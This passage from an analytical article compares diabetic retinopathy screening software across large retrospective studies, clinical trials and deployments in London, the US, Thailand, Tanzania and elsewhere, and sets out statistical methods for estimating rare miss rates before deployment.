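| OphtAI | 13.2% | 87.3% | 98.5% | 95.8% | 55% |
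| Remidio | 8.6% | 83.5% | 98.9% | 97.1% | 50% |
| Retmarker | 18.2% | 79.5% | 96.7% | 97.7% | 56% |

No system in this comparison missed proliferative disease as often as algorithm A did, but OphtAI still missed about 83 of the 1,978 proliferative visits, while NEC missed about 10. Overall sensitivity for referable DR ranged from 83.7% to 98.7%, and most of the variation came from mild DR with maculopathy, by far the most common referable category.

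The products' results differ partly because they use different thresholds. NEC missed very little but flagged 73.5% of all visits, whereas MONA flagged only 22.8%. But EyeArt had almost the same sensitivity as NEC (98.2% against 98.7%) and flagged a far smaller share of patients without referable disease (39.8% against 69.5%), which suggests that it also ranked patients better. In the intended use, human graders would check every flagged visit, so a false alarm would take up grading time rather than a hospital appointment.

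The approximately 5,600 ungradable visits deserve more attention than the study gives them. MONA appears to have returned negative results for roughly 63% of them, compared with 5% for EyeArt. Software may have been able to read some of the photographs from these visits. But if a programme acted on every negative result, thousands of patients could be cleared on the basis of photographs that trained graders had rejected.

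Rudnicka and colleagues conclude that all eight systems did at least as well as the human graders who see the photographs first. For proliferative disease, this depends on how the graders' detections are counted. The graders called 95.8% of proliferative visits referable, and every system matched that. They recognised some DR in 98.4% of those visits, a level that only DRISTi, EyeArt and NEC reached. The second comparison is fairer because the systems also flagged any DR.

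Few of the missed patients needed urgent care. Among 18,887 referable cases with good eyesight, each system missed 5 to 24 that the screening programme had referred urgently for DR and 6 to 56 that it had referred less urgently. Most of the other missed patients had further photographs at intervals of one to six months. Adding a rule that sent patients with poorer eyesight to a human grader, whatever the software's result, raised the lowest sensitivity for referable DR among the systems from about 84% to 87%.

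### Ethnic groups and age

About 39% of the London visits were by South Asian patients, 32% by White patients and 17% by Black patients. Each system's sensitivity for moderate-to-severe and proliferative disease typically varied by less than two percentage points between ethnic groups. Rudnicka and colleagues found no systematic ethnic bias, but some systems showed larger differences when milder referable cases were included.

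| System | Sensitivity: White | Black | South Asian | False alarms: White | Black | South Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRISTi | 91.0% | 83.9% | 86.4% | 54.4% | 37.8% | 38.5% |
| Retmarker | 87.6% | 80.3% | 82.8% | 32.5% | 23.6% | 19.4% |
| EyeArt | 97.8% | 98.5% | 98.3% | 35.8% | 48.1% | 39.7% |
| MONA | 82.5% | 84.0% | 84.6% | 10.0% | 16.3% | 15.1% |

The sensitivities exclude ungradable visits, and a false alarm is any flagged visit without referable DR. DRISTi and Retmarker flagged Black patients less often than White patients, both among those with referable disease and among those without it. EyeArt and MONA flagged Black patients more often in both groups. The scores seem to shift relative to a fixed threshold, in a direction that depends on the product, although the mix of mild cases may also differ between Black and White patients. If the only cause were that lesions are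 harder to see in darker retinas, all four products should have missed more disease in Black patients.

Age had a larger effect. OphtAI's sensitivity was 97.3% in patients under 30 but 85.2% in those aged 75 or over, and its false alarm rate rose from 24.2% to 35.8%. Because both kinds of error increased, a different threshold for older patients would not fix both. Rudnicka and colleagues suggest that cataracts and small pupils are the likely cause. Human graders also did worse with older patients. Over a longer period in two London programmes, they recognised 99.4% of active proliferative disease as referable in patients under 30 and 91.7% in the oldest group.

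### Do newer systems fail less?

The lowest sensitivity for proliferative disease was 74.4% in the American study and 95.8% in the English one. The tests differed in almost every respect, so the gap in sensitivity may not reflect four years of progress.

| | Veterans' records | London records |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | About 95% male | About 53% male |
| Years of photographs | 2006–2018 | 2021–2022 |
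| Cameras | One Topcon model | Several approved models |
| Pupil dilation | Routine in Atlanta only | Routine |
| Ungradable visits | 11.1% | About 2.8% |
| Referral rule | Any DR or ungradable | Maculopathy, or moderate or worse DR |
| Human grades | Original VA grades, with 735 visits regraded | Final grade from up to three graders |
| Proliferative visits | 215, with about 43 in the regraded set | 1,978 |

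Eyenuk, Retmarker and OphtAI took part in both studies, but because the results were anonymized, only Eyenuk's product, EyeArt, can be compared across them. EyeArt caught every proliferative case in the VA's regraded set and 99.4% in London. It was already good, so its result can't be used to judge whether the weak algorithms improved. Algorithm A may have improved, or its maker may not have taken part in London. Two of the companies in the American study, Airdoc and Retina-AI Health, were invited to the English study but did not participate.

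Comparison with an older English study gives better evidence of progress. Retina Today reports that Tufail and co-workers tested three systems on 20,258 patients. Two had sensitivities of 85% and 94% for referable disease, with false positive rates of 47.7% and 80%, and the third flagged every patient as diseased or ungradable. In the 2025 study, Remidio had a sensitivity of 87.0% with 19.1% false positives, and EyeArt 98.2% with 39.8%. The two studies may count false positives differently, but the difference in rates is large enough to suggest a real improvement.

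EyeArt's results show that accuracy in one evaluation can be a poor guide to accuracy in another. *The Value of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Screening with the EyeArt System*, which covers more than 100,000 visits, reports a sensitivity of 91.3% and a specificity of 91.1% for version 2.0. Version 3.0.0 was more sensitive in London, but it flagged 26.4% of patients with no DR. A programme that planned its staffing around the earlier specificity would have had far too few graders.

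### Companies that stayed away

Lee and colleagues invited 23 companies, but 18 did not complete the study. Rudnicka and colleagues invited 25, and 17 did not take part. Google and the makers of IDx-DR, a system that did well in its own clinical trial, were among the missing companies in both studies.

If companies that expect poor results are more likely to refuse to take part, the published results will be better than those of the market as a whole. Rudnicka and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the companies that took part may have trained their systems on populations similar to London's. Companies can also refuse for reasons unrelated to performance, such as an incompatible camera or the cost of preparing the software. The size of the bias is unknown, but it probably makes commercial systems as a whole look better than they are, so some systems on sale may perform worse than the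 worst in either study.

Lee and colleagues concealed the products' identities to encourage companies to join. The University of Washington's *AI algorithms detect diabetic eye disease inconsistently* quotes Aaron Lee, the lead researcher, as calling the inconsistent results "alarming" because clinics were using these algorithms. But a clinic that owned one of them had no way to find out which results applied to it. Cleland, Tufail and colleagues (2025), in *Independent and openly reported head-to-head comparative validation studies of AI medical devices*, compare this to a cancer trial that finds a drug effective but keeps its name secret. They propose that studies name every product, publish the list of companies invited, set the required accuracy in advance and repeat the test when new versions appear. Several of them also worked on the English study, which named its products and still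 recruited 32% of the companies it invited, compared with 22% for Lee and colleagues. Anonymity may therefore gain less cooperation than Lee and colleagues hoped, though the prospect of a national contract probably helped recruitment in England.

A smaller comparison of named systems shows why one good result isn't enough to choose a product. The International Centre for Eye Health's *Comparing AI Models for Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* (2026) describes a test of four systems on 689 patients in Tanzania, 93 of whom had proliferative DR. Three systems caught all 93, and the fourth, SELENA+, missed one. The table compares the three products that were also in the London study and includes ungradable visits in sensitivity.

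| System | Sensitivity, London | Sensitivity, Tanzania | Specificity, London | Specificity, Tanzania |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OphtAI | 83.5% | 83.9% | 74.5% | 79.0% |
| Remidio | 80.3% | 93.7% | 80.9% | 70.3% |
| MONA | 75.2% | 89.5% | 86.5% | 76.8% |

OphtAI was the most sensitive of the three systems in London and the least sensitive in Tanzania. The software versions may have differed, and the Tanzanian patients had much more disease. Even so, a Tanzanian health service that chose the system with the highest sensitivity in London would have chosen the one that missed the most patients with disease in Tanzania.

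### Errors in the human grades

Researchers can use large screening records to measure how often a product fails across a whole health service, including on rare disease that small test sets barely contain, but the accuracy of the results depends on the human grades. In the London programme, a second grader checks every visit at which the first grader finds DR, but only 10% of the rest. Most diseased eyes that the first grader misses therefore stay recorded as healthy.

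Suppose 1,000 patients have referable DR and the first grader finds no DR in 30 of them. The second check corrects 3, leaving 27 with the wrong label. If a system misses 20 of the 973 correctly labelled patients and 13 of the 27 mislabelled ones, its measured sensitivity is 97.9% but its true sensitivity is 96.7%. The 14 mislabelled patients it correctly flags count as false alarms. Regrading a random sample of visits that both the grader and the software cleared would show how often both miss referable DR.

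The software in these studies also didn't affect anyone's care, so the records can't show whether graders would have become less careful after a negative result, whether flagged patients would have kept their appointments, or how photographers would have responded. If the software rejects a picture in a clinic, staff can retake it while the patient is still there, but they have no reason to retake a blurred picture that the software clears.

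## Clinical trials and use in clinics

In prospective studies, researchers enrol patients first and then run the software on new photographs in working clinics, so the studies include the staff who take the pictures and the patients who must act on the results. They are much smaller than the comparisons on screening records and provide less evidence about rare errors, but they can reveal failures that have little to do with the network, such as a dirty lens or a slow internet connection.

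### The IDx-DR trial

IDx-DR is a lesion-based system, and most of its detectors are CNNs. To test it, Abràmoff and colleagues enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care practices in the United States from January to July 2017. Practice staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures after four hours of training. Every practice used a Topcon NW400 camera. IDx, which sells the system, paid for the trial, but an outside company held the locked software and denied IDx access to it until the data were final.

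The trial was for adults with no earlier diagnosis of DR. It excluded people with:

- persistent vision loss, blurred vision or floaters
- a previous diagnosis of macular oedema, severe or proliferative DR, radiation damage to the retina or a blocked retinal vein
- previous laser treatment or surgery on the retina, or injections into the eye
- a condition or medicine that made the camera's flash unsafe for them
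- a place in another eye study, any other condition the investigator thought disqualifying, or difficulty understanding or consenting to the trial

These exclusions suit a product meant for first-time detection. They also mean the results don't apply to eyes with laser scars or to patients who already have symptoms.

Certified photographers then took a second set of pictures through widened pupils, and a reading centre in Wisconsin graded them. This set covered more than twice as much of the retina and came in stereo pairs, which show depth and so make swelling visible. Patients also had optical coherence tomography (OCT), a scan that measures the thickness of the retina. The table shows how many of the 819 fully analysed patients IDx-DR flagged.

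| Reference diagnosis | Flagged by IDx-DR | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate or worse DR, or macular oedema | 173 of 198 | 87.4% |
| Sight-threatening disease, from photographs | 37 of 38 | 97.4% |
| Sight-threatening disease, from photographs or OCT | 47 of 51 | 92.2% |
| Swelling at the centre of the macula, from OCT | 16 of 19 | 84.2% |
| Proliferative DR | 16 of 16 | 100% |
| No DR or mild DR | 65 of 621 | 10.5% |

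After statistical adjustment, the published sensitivity was 87.2% and the specificity 90.7%. The team had to adjust the specificity because it had recruited extra patients with poor blood sugar control partway through the trial to get enough cases of DR. Both figures exceeded their targets of 85% and 82.5%, respectively. The confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true value could be below the 85% target.

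IDx-DR detected every case of DR beyond the lowest referable level. The 25 cases it missed were therefore borderline cases or cases of macular oedema, including the one sight-threatening case it missed on photographs. It made no gross errors of the kind algorithm A made on the veterans' photographs, but 16 proliferative cases are too few to show that such errors are rare.

#### Why sensitivity fell from 97%

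An almost identical version of the system had reached a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory dataset. Abràmoff and colleagues think the trial's stricter reference standard explains part of the drop. In the laboratory study, experts graded the same flat photographs that the software received, so haemorrhages outside the frame and swelling without exudates could not count as misses, as they could in the trial. The trial's reference photographs were also better because experienced photographers took them. The trial also enrolled patients before anyone knew their diagnosis or the quality of their pictures, which leaves less room for a favourable selection of cases.

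The first explanation is convincing. IDx-DR received two photographs of each eye, and the CNN that Yip and colleagues tested lost about seven percentage points of sensitivity when it received two views instead of seven. Flat photographs are also a poor guide to swelling, since even with stereo pairs the reading centre recognised only 6 of the 19 cases of central swelling that OCT found. So some of the fall from 97% to 87% comes from a change in what counted as disease, and the software may have read its own photographs nearly as well as before. Experts would have to grade the photographs that IDx-DR received to measure how much of the fall this explains.

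A sensitivity of 87% is also higher than ophthalmologists achieved in some earlier studies. Abràmoff and colleagues cite sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73% for ophthalmologists who examined the eye directly, measured against the same severity scale.

#### Patients missing from the analysis

The accuracy figures leave out 73 of the 892 people who completed the trial. The reading centre had no complete grade for 40 of them, and IDx-DR gave no grade for the other 33. If the software had been wrong about all 40, sensitivity would have been 80.7%.

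The missing patients were harder to photograph. About 48% had a cloudy lens or one that graders couldn't assess, against 10% of the analysed group. Black patients made up 47% of the missing group and 28% of the analysed one. Abràmoff and colleagues describe this racial difference as not significant, but a simple comparison of the two shares gives a p-value of about 0.001. The difference could be due to cataract, the clinic, pigmentation or something else. The finding that accuracy did not vary with race therefore applies only to patients whose pictures were good enough to analyse.

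The trial also did not test camera shift, because every site used the same camera model. Approving a product for one camera is a sensible way to prevent failures from camera shift, but it works only if clinics use no other camera.

### False alarms where disease is rare

*Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence–Based Grading of Diabetic Retinopathy in Primary Care* (Kanagasingam, Xiao and colleagues, 2018) tested a different system at one practice in Western Australia. It combined an Inception-v3 CNN with rules for individual lesions. Over six months, nurses photographed 193 patients with diabetes, and the system flagged 17 of them. An ophthalmologist found that only two of the 17 (12%) needed a referral, one with moderate and one with severe DR.

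This result reflects the low prevalence of the disease in the practice rather than a collapse in the system's performance. Its specificity was 92%, almost the same as the 93% it achieved on stored images in the laboratory. But only about one in a hundred patients in the practice had the disease, compared with about one in three in typical laboratory collections, so the 15 false alarms far outnumbered the two real cases.

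The study provides almost no evidence about how often the system misses disease, because a system with 50% sensitivity would detect both of two diseased patients a quarter of the time.

Six of the false alarms came from drusen, yellow deposits that are common in older eyes and look like hard exudates. Others came from reflections off a dirty lens, uneven exposure at the edge of the picture, and the natural sheen of the retina. Sheen seems to have caused false alarms in IDx-DR too. Its specificity was lower in patients under 65, and Abràmoff and colleagues attribute this to younger people's more reflective retinas, whose sheen the software can mistake for exudates. Separate lesion detectors evidently don't prevent this error, since an exudate detector can mistake a bright patch for a lesion just as a whole-image network can.

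People without diabetes can be used to check for false positives, because they cannot have DR. *Ocular biomarkers* (2024) describes a test of three algorithms on 433 people. At least one algorithm reported DR in 99 of them, and blood tests and medical records confirmed that 29 of the 99 had no diabetes. All three algorithms flagged only 14 of the 99, while 57 had a positive result from just one. A clinic could avoid some false positives by requiring two products to agree, but it would then miss patients whose DR only one of them detects.

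Kanagasingam and colleagues recommend that an ophthalmologist check every positive result before the patient is referred. At the practice in their study, the ophthalmologist would have had to read the photographs of fewer than one patient in ten. This check would catch most false alarms but none of the missed cases.

### Google's system in Thai clinics

Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and around 200 retinal specialists, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Nurses at local clinics photograph patients' eyes and send the pictures to a specialist elsewhere. Results can take up to ten weeks, while Google's system could in principle provide them in under ten minutes.

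Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) visited 11 clinics over eight months for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, interviewing nurses and watching them screen patients. The main problem was that the system required better images than the clinics could reliably produce. Nurses screened dozens of patients an hour, often in poorly darkened rooms, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images.

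If the system rejected an image, the patient was supposed to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. This was a serious burden for people who had no car or could not easily take time off work. Nurses were frustrated when the system rejected pictures in which they could see no disease, and some spent time retaking or editing photographs to get them accepted. Editing is worrying because it changes the pixels that the network reads. Raising the contrast of a dim picture, for example, might let it pass the quality check without restoring the lost detail.

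The system also ran on remote servers, so the clinic had to upload every photograph over its internet connection. One nurse told the researchers that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic could screen only ten of them in the first two hours.

*Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) explains that the team changed the rule for rejected images during the study. Eye specialists began to review these images with the patients' medical records and referred only the patients who needed it. This reduced unnecessary travel but brought back some of the specialist work that the software was supposed to save.

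#### The accuracy study

*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) measured the system's accuracy at nine Thai primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. The study included 7,651 patients and, much as the IDx-DR trial did, excluded people with known severe disease or earlier retinal treatment. A regional retina specialist also read every image as a safety check. The table compares the system with the regional specialist on sight-threatening DR, using a panel of retina specialists as the reference.

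| | Google's system | Regional specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 91.4% (87.1% to 95.0%) | 84.8% (79.4% to 90.0%) |
| Specificity | 95.4% (94.1% to 96.7%) | 95.5% (94.1% to 96.7%) |

The system missed fewer cases than the specialists without raising more false alarms. The confidence intervals are wide for a study of this size. They are about as wide as one would expect from 200 patients with sight-threatening disease and 1,000 without, so the accuracy figures probably come from a sample of the patients.

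*Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy* (Yuan and Lee, 2022), a commentary on the study, traces the system to Gulshan's 2016 paper, which used Inception-v3 CNNs, though the clinics may have had a later version. If the system did come from that paper, the study is good evidence that a CNN developed on American and Indian photographs can keep its accuracy in another country.

The two Thai studies are compatible because a system can be right about nearly all the patients it grades and still leave many others ungraded. In the accuracy study, 31.5% of patients received a referral, a figure that combines referrals for DR, macular oedema, ungradable images and poor eyesight. Sensitivity for disease doesn't measure how many of those referrals were due to ungradable images.

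### Refused images and wrong diagnoses

Rejecting an image is safer than missing DR, provided that someone follows up. A patient with DR who gets a negative result has no reason to seek help before the next screening, which may be a year away. If the software rejects the image instead, the patient at least knows that the examination is incomplete, and staff can retake the picture, dilate the pupil or arrange a referral.

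IDx-DR's quality check provides some of that follow-up. The software checks the area covered, focus, colour and exposure within seconds, while the patient is still at the camera. If the pictures fail, the operator retakes them, up to three attempts in all. If all three fail, the operator widens the patient's pupils with drops and has three more attempts. About 65% of patients passed at the first attempt, and 24% needed drops. In the end, the software rejected the pictures of only 33 of the 852 patients for whom the reading centre had a complete grade.

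Ten of those 33 had referable disease. The table shows how the effect on the trial's results depends on what would have happened to them next. Sensitivity here means the share of diseased patients who reach a specialist because of a positive or refused result, if everyone referred attends.

| Outcome for the 33 refused patients | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Left out of the calculation, as in the trial | 87.4% | 89.5% |
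| All go to a specialist | 88.0% | 86.3% |
| None has any further examination | 83.2% | 89.9% |

The loss was only four points because retakes and dilating drops had already produced usable images for most of the difficult patients. In the Thai clinics, where the system rejected more than a fifth of images, the same neglect would have caused a much larger loss.

A quality check can also be too lenient. *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care* (Krogh, Ørskov et al., 2026) tested the RetinaLyze system at ten Danish general practices. The software could mark images as unreadable but never did, while two experienced human graders judged 68 images (18.6%) ungradable. RetinaLyze uses a support vector machine to find red lesions, so this result isn't evidence about CNNs.

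Krogh and colleagues analysed the results with and without the poor images. The software's quality check passed every picture, so it offered no protection against the 62 ungradable images in the analysis. The software reported no DR in 58 of them, but an ophthalmologist found DR in two of those 58 eyes on examination. These were two of the system's five misses among 19 diseased eyes, and removing the poor images raised its sensitivity from 73.7% to 80.0%. Neither percentage is precise because so few eyes were diseased.

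An Australian study, *Real-world artificial intelligence-based opportunistic screening for diabetic retinopathy*, found a less extreme version of the same problem. Human graders could not grade the photographs of 33 of the 236 patients. The AI system gave no result for 4 of the 33, reported referable DR in 22 and cleared 7. The published sensitivity of 96.9% comes from the other 203 patients, and it fell to 85.9% under an unfavourable assumption about the ungradable ones. Most of the ungradable photographs led to a referral, which is the safer outcome, but the system cleared 7 patients without a reliable examination.

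How strict a quality check should be depends partly on what patients do afterwards. Suppose 20 patients with DR have poor photographs. If the software rejects all the photographs and 30% of the patients see a specialist, 6 are diagnosed. If it grades the photographs with a sensitivity of 70%, it flags 14 patients, and if 60% of those see a specialist because they have been told they have a disease, about 8 are diagnosed. Grading poor photographs finds more disease in this example, but it also gives 6 patients with DR a negative result. Retaking the photographs on the spot avoids having to choose between rejecting and grading poor ones, so a fast check at the camera is very important.

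### The Tanzanian randomised trial

Yuan and Lee objected that the practical benefits of immediate AI results, such as better attendance at specialist appointments, were "implied but unproven". A randomised trial in Tanzania has since directly tested the effect on attendance. The London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine announced the trial's main results in October 2026 in *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care*.

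A trial in Tanzania included 2,378 people at 24 hospitals. Half had AI-supported screening and got their result and face-to-face counselling straight after the photograph. The other half had standard screening, in which a human grader read the photographs later. They typically got their results and counselling by phone after two to four weeks, according to the trial's protocol, *Artificial intelligence-supported diabetic retinopathy screening in Tanzania*.

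The International Centre for Eye Health's *Artificial Intelligence for DR detection in LMICs* reports that, among patients with referable DR, 35.9% of the AI group attended a specialist clinic within eight weeks, compared with 18.2% of the standard group. Those in the AI group who attended also went sooner, after an average of 10.9 days, compared with 36.9 days in the standard group.

The eight-week limit somewhat favours the AI group. Patients in the standard group who waited four weeks for a phone call had only four weeks left to attend, so some may have attended after the limit. But removing this delay is part of what the software does, so it would be wrong to correct for it entirely.

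#### What the result implies about accuracy

The trial used SELENA+, a system from the Singaporean company EyRis. Cleland, Makupa and colleagues (2024) explain why they chose it in *Implementing an artificial intelligence system into a diabetic eye screening programme*. It works offline, which avoids the connection problems seen in Thailand, and it keeps patients' images inside the country, as Tanzanian law requires unless there is a formal transfer agreement. It was also licensed for the programme's Topcon camera and had performed well in Zambia. No company had trained a licensed DR system on African data. Cleland and colleagues don't describe the network's architecture, so the trial is evidence about commercial software rather than about CNNs specifically.

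The trial's announcements report attendance but not the accuracy of SELENA+ or the share of ungradable images. The closest figures come from the International Centre for Eye Health's August 2026 comparison of four systems. SELENA+ had a sensitivity of 91.8% and a specificity of 72.9% on stored photographs from the Kilimanjaro region.

The main result accounts for missed disease. According to a copy of the trial's registration on MedPath, UK-certified graders decided which patients truly had referable DR, regardless of the software's result. A patient whom SELENA+ wrongly cleared is therefore still included in the AI group's total, and would usually count as not attending. If sensitivity was also 91.8% in the trial and none of the missed patients attended, about 39% of the correctly flagged patients attended.

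At that rate of attendance, a system with a sensitivity of only 47% would have brought as many diseased patients to the clinic as standard screening did. Prompt results can evidently make up for many missed cases when most patients never act on results that arrive late. But the calculation is a poor reason to buy inaccurate software, because it counts moderate and proliferative cases equally and ignores the harm of telling diseased patients that their eyes are healthy.

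The main result doesn't account for false alarms. With a specificity of 72.9%, SELENA+ would refer about 27 of every 100 people without referable DR to a specialist, in a country with 0.8 ophthalmologists per million people. Nearly two-thirds of the patients with referable DR in the AI group still hadn't attended their referral after eight weeks.

A smaller trial in Rwanda found an effect in the same direction. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*, a review, reports that 51.5% of patients who got immediate AI results took up their referral, compared with 39.6% of those who waited for a human grader. The evidence is weaker (p = 0.048). The trial randomised only the 275 patients the software had flagged, so its percentages include false alarms, leave out everyone the software missed, and can't be compared directly with the Tanzanian ones.

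#### Other eye diseases

Replacing a human grader can also remove checks that DR accuracy figures don't measure. Cleland and colleagues note that SELENA+ does not refer people for other blinding diseases such as glaucoma, which a human grader would usually notice. In the IDx-DR trial, 6 of the 11 patients with an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, got a negative result. The software worked as designed, but a patient may reasonably take "no referral needed" to mean that the eye is healthy.

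### Why few incident reports do not mean few failures

Regulators such as the FDA collect reports of injuries and malfunctions from manufacturers and clinicians, and manufacturers sometimes recall a faulty product. These reports and recalls can reveal a serious fault, but they are a poor measure of how often DR software misses disease.

A miss goes unnoticed at the time because the patient usually has no symptoms and the clinic has no second opinion. Abràmoff and colleagues knew about their 25 missed patients only because a reading centre had graded everyone. In ordinary use, the regulator learns of a miss only if the patient comes back, a clinician finds the disease and looks up the old photograph, and somebody decides that the software was at fault and reports it. Suppose a product misses 200 patients, half of whom later get a diagnosis. If clinicians check the old photograph in a fifth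 of those cases and report a quarter of the errors they find, the regulator receives five reports.

Clinicians may also see no reason to report a missed case. A product with 87% sensitivity misses 13 of every 100 patients with referable DR even when it works as authorised, so a single miss doesn't prove a malfunction. Even with a complete list of misses, the regulator couldn't calculate a failure rate without knowing how many patients with referable DR the product had examined.

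Routine clinical records have similar gaps. *Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using artificial intelligence* describes NaIA-RD, a system that advises general practitioners (GPs) on whether to refer each patient. Among 22,962 screenings from 2020 to 2023, the records contain 180 false negatives, or less than 1%. But a case was counted as a false negative only if the GP overruled the software and referred the patient. Cases that both the software and the GP missed were recorded as true negatives.

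Most of the 180 cases counted as misses were not misses. The second round of grading found no DR in 150 of them and moderate or worse DR in only three. An ophthalmologist reviewed the one severe case among those three and found no signs of DR in the photographs. The count also leaves out the most important misses.

The recorded false positives were also misleading. An ophthalmologist who didn't see the earlier grades reviewed 328 cases from 2020 and 2021 that NaIA-RD had flagged for referral but the GP had graded as mild. The ophthalmologist agreed with the software in 306 of them (93%). The team had picked difficult cases, so this share doesn't apply to all the system's false positives. But the review shows that a GP can overrule a correct result, so that a needed referral is missed and the software's result is recorded as an error.

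Images that the system rejects are even less likely to appear in an incident database. If a Thai patient whose photograph the system rejected never went to the specialist, the patient's retina went unexamined, but the software had given no wrong diagnosis and nobody had a malfunction to report.

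## Estimating the frequency and severity of failure before deployment

Incident reports and clinical records reveal only a small part of the disease that software misses, so a clinic needs an estimate of the failure rate before it relies on a product. A workable procedure has five steps:

1. Define the failure, such as a negative result for a patient with proliferative DR.
2. List the camera models, clinics and patient groups that the software will meet.
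3. Collect photographs from each of them, graded by experts who can't see the software's results.
4. Freeze the network, the preprocessing, the quality check and the referral threshold.
5. Run the software once, and report the worst group's results next to the average.

Researchers often skip the fourth step. *A Review of Machine Learning Approaches to Eye Disease Detection* (Oladele, Alimi and Olugbara, 2026) found that much of the work maximises five-grade accuracy without choosing a threshold for referral. Such a study can't be used to predict how many patients a clinic would miss. Freezing the network matters too, because a retrained copy that differs only in its random seed may behave differently on images from a new camera.

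An evaluation should report how many photographs the software rejects, because those patients would need another examination. It should also include a worst-case analysis that counts each rejection as a wrong answer. The FDA published both kinds of result when it cleared EyeArt for the Topcon NW400 camera in 2023. EyeArt flagged 68 of the 72 eyes with referable DR that it could analyse, a sensitivity of 94.4%. It gave no result for two other eyes with referable DR, and counting those as misses lowers sensitivity to 91.9%.

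The 91.9% sensitivity figure excludes ten eyes that the human graders couldn't grade. In the worst case, where all ten had referable DR and EyeArt cleared them, sensitivity would have been 81%.

### How many cases rule out a rare failure

Suppose a system misses a share *p* of proliferative cases, and its errors are independent. The chance that it detects all of *n* cases is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The upper bound on the miss rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

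$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. It gives a one-sided 95% bound, so if the true miss rate were any higher, we would see no misses less than 5% of the time.

IDx-DR detected all 16 proliferative cases in its trial, but its true miss rate could still be as high as 17%. The table shows how slowly this upper bound falls as the number of cases grows. The last column assumes that 1% of the people screened have proliferative DR, about the same as in the London records.

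| Proliferative cases, none missed | Upper bound on the miss rate | People to screen |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 17.1% | 1,600 |
| 59 | 5.0% | 5,900 |
| 93 | 3.2% | 9,300 |
| 299 | 1.0% | 29,900 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 299,500 |

The row for 93 cases matches the Tanzanian comparison, in which three systems caught every proliferative case.

To show a miss rate below 1%, a study needs 299 cases if it finds no misses, 473 if it finds one and 628 if it finds two. Even a system with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 cases without a miss.

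Stored photographs are the most practical source of large numbers of severe cases. NEC's system missed about 10 of the 1,978 proliferative visits in London, which gives an upper bound of roughly 0.9% on its miss rate. A developer could also collect severe cases from eye hospitals, but hospital photographs often come from better cameras and more experienced staff, so the test would include too few of the imaging conditions that cause failures.

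The cases must also be independent. If 299 eyes come from 150 patients, and the software is always either right about both of a patient's eyes or wrong about both, the study effectively has 150 cases. Its bound is then 2% instead of 1%. Repeated visits by the same patient cause a similar problem, which affects the London figure.

Eyenuk accounted for paired eyes in the EyeArt study with a clustered bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples patients at random and recalculates the result. This method works well for paired eyes but poorly when errors are rare. With the Topcon camera, EyeArt detected 30 of 31 eyes with sight-threatening disease, and the published confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 89.5% to 100%. The upper limit is impossible because the system missed an eye. The lower limit is too high, since an exact calculation puts it at about 86% even if all 31 eyes were independent.

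### Cameras that nobody tested

The bound applies only to the population that the test cases came from. Suppose a system detects all 299 proliferative cases photographed with camera A. If a clinic later takes 10% of its photographs with camera B, the overall miss rate could be as high as

$$0.9 \times 1\% + 0.1 \times 100\% = 10.9\%$$

The 100% is an upper bound rather than a forecast, and most camera changes do far less damage. But the test contains no information about camera B, so statistics alone can't justify a lower number. Testing another 10,000 cases on camera A would improve only the first term. A small sample from camera B would help far more, since 59 cases without a miss would lower the second term from 10 percentage points to 0.5.

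The same formula applies to clinics. If a system works at six randomly chosen clinics, the upper bound on the share of clinics where it would collapse is 39%. With ten clinics, the number in the IDx-DR trial, the bound is 26%. Even these bounds are optimistic, because trial sites are rarely a random sample. A study with thousands of patients at a few sites can therefore measure performance precisely at those sites but provide little evidence about performance elsewhere.

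### Reporting the worst group

An average can hide failures in a small group, so a report should give sensitivity, specificity and refusals for every camera and patient group on the original list. It should also give them for combinations of camera and patient group, because a system might work for older patients on a desktop camera and for young patients on a portable one, but fail for older patients on the portable one.

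The lowest sensitivity among several groups partly reflects chance. If 12 groups each contain 50 diseased patients and the true sensitivity is 90% in all of them, the lowest observed sensitivity will average about 83%. The developer should therefore choose the groups before seeing the results and calculate a confidence interval for each. If a group's sensitivity looks suspiciously low, the developer should test a second, larger sample from that group.

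Most studies are too small to estimate miss rates in subgroups. Of the 171 people in the accuracy analysis for EyeArt and the Topcon, 147 were White, 18 were Black and one was Asian. If referable DR was as common among the Black participants as in the whole study, roughly four of them had it. Even if EyeArt detected all four, its true miss rate among Black patients could be as high as 53%. Showing a miss rate below 5% in each of 12 groups would take at least 708 patients with the disease in total, and the system would have to detect every one.

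### Weighting misses by harm

Sensitivity gives every missed patient the same weight. Clinical guidelines don't. Abràmoff and colleagues cite American recommendations that people with moderate DR have more frequent follow-up, while those with severe or proliferative DR or macular oedema need immediate evaluation. A simple measure of harm multiplies the number of misses at each stage by the harm of a year without treatment and by the length of the delay:

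$$\text{harm} = \sum_{s} m_s \, h_s \, d_s$$

Here *m* is the number of misses at stage *s*, *h* is the harm per year of delay, and *d* is the delay in years.

The next table compares two hypothetical systems with the same specificity on 1,000 patients with referable DR. In this example, missed patients with moderate or severe DR wait a year for their next screening, while those with proliferative DR notice symptoms and seek help after six months.

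| Stage | Patients | Harm per year | Delay in years | Missed by system A | Missed by system B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 800 | 1 | 1 | 48 | 112 |
| Severe | 150 | 6 | 1 | 18 | 3 |
| Proliferative | 50 | 30 | 0.5 | 12 | 1 |
| Total | 1,000 | | | 78 | 116 |

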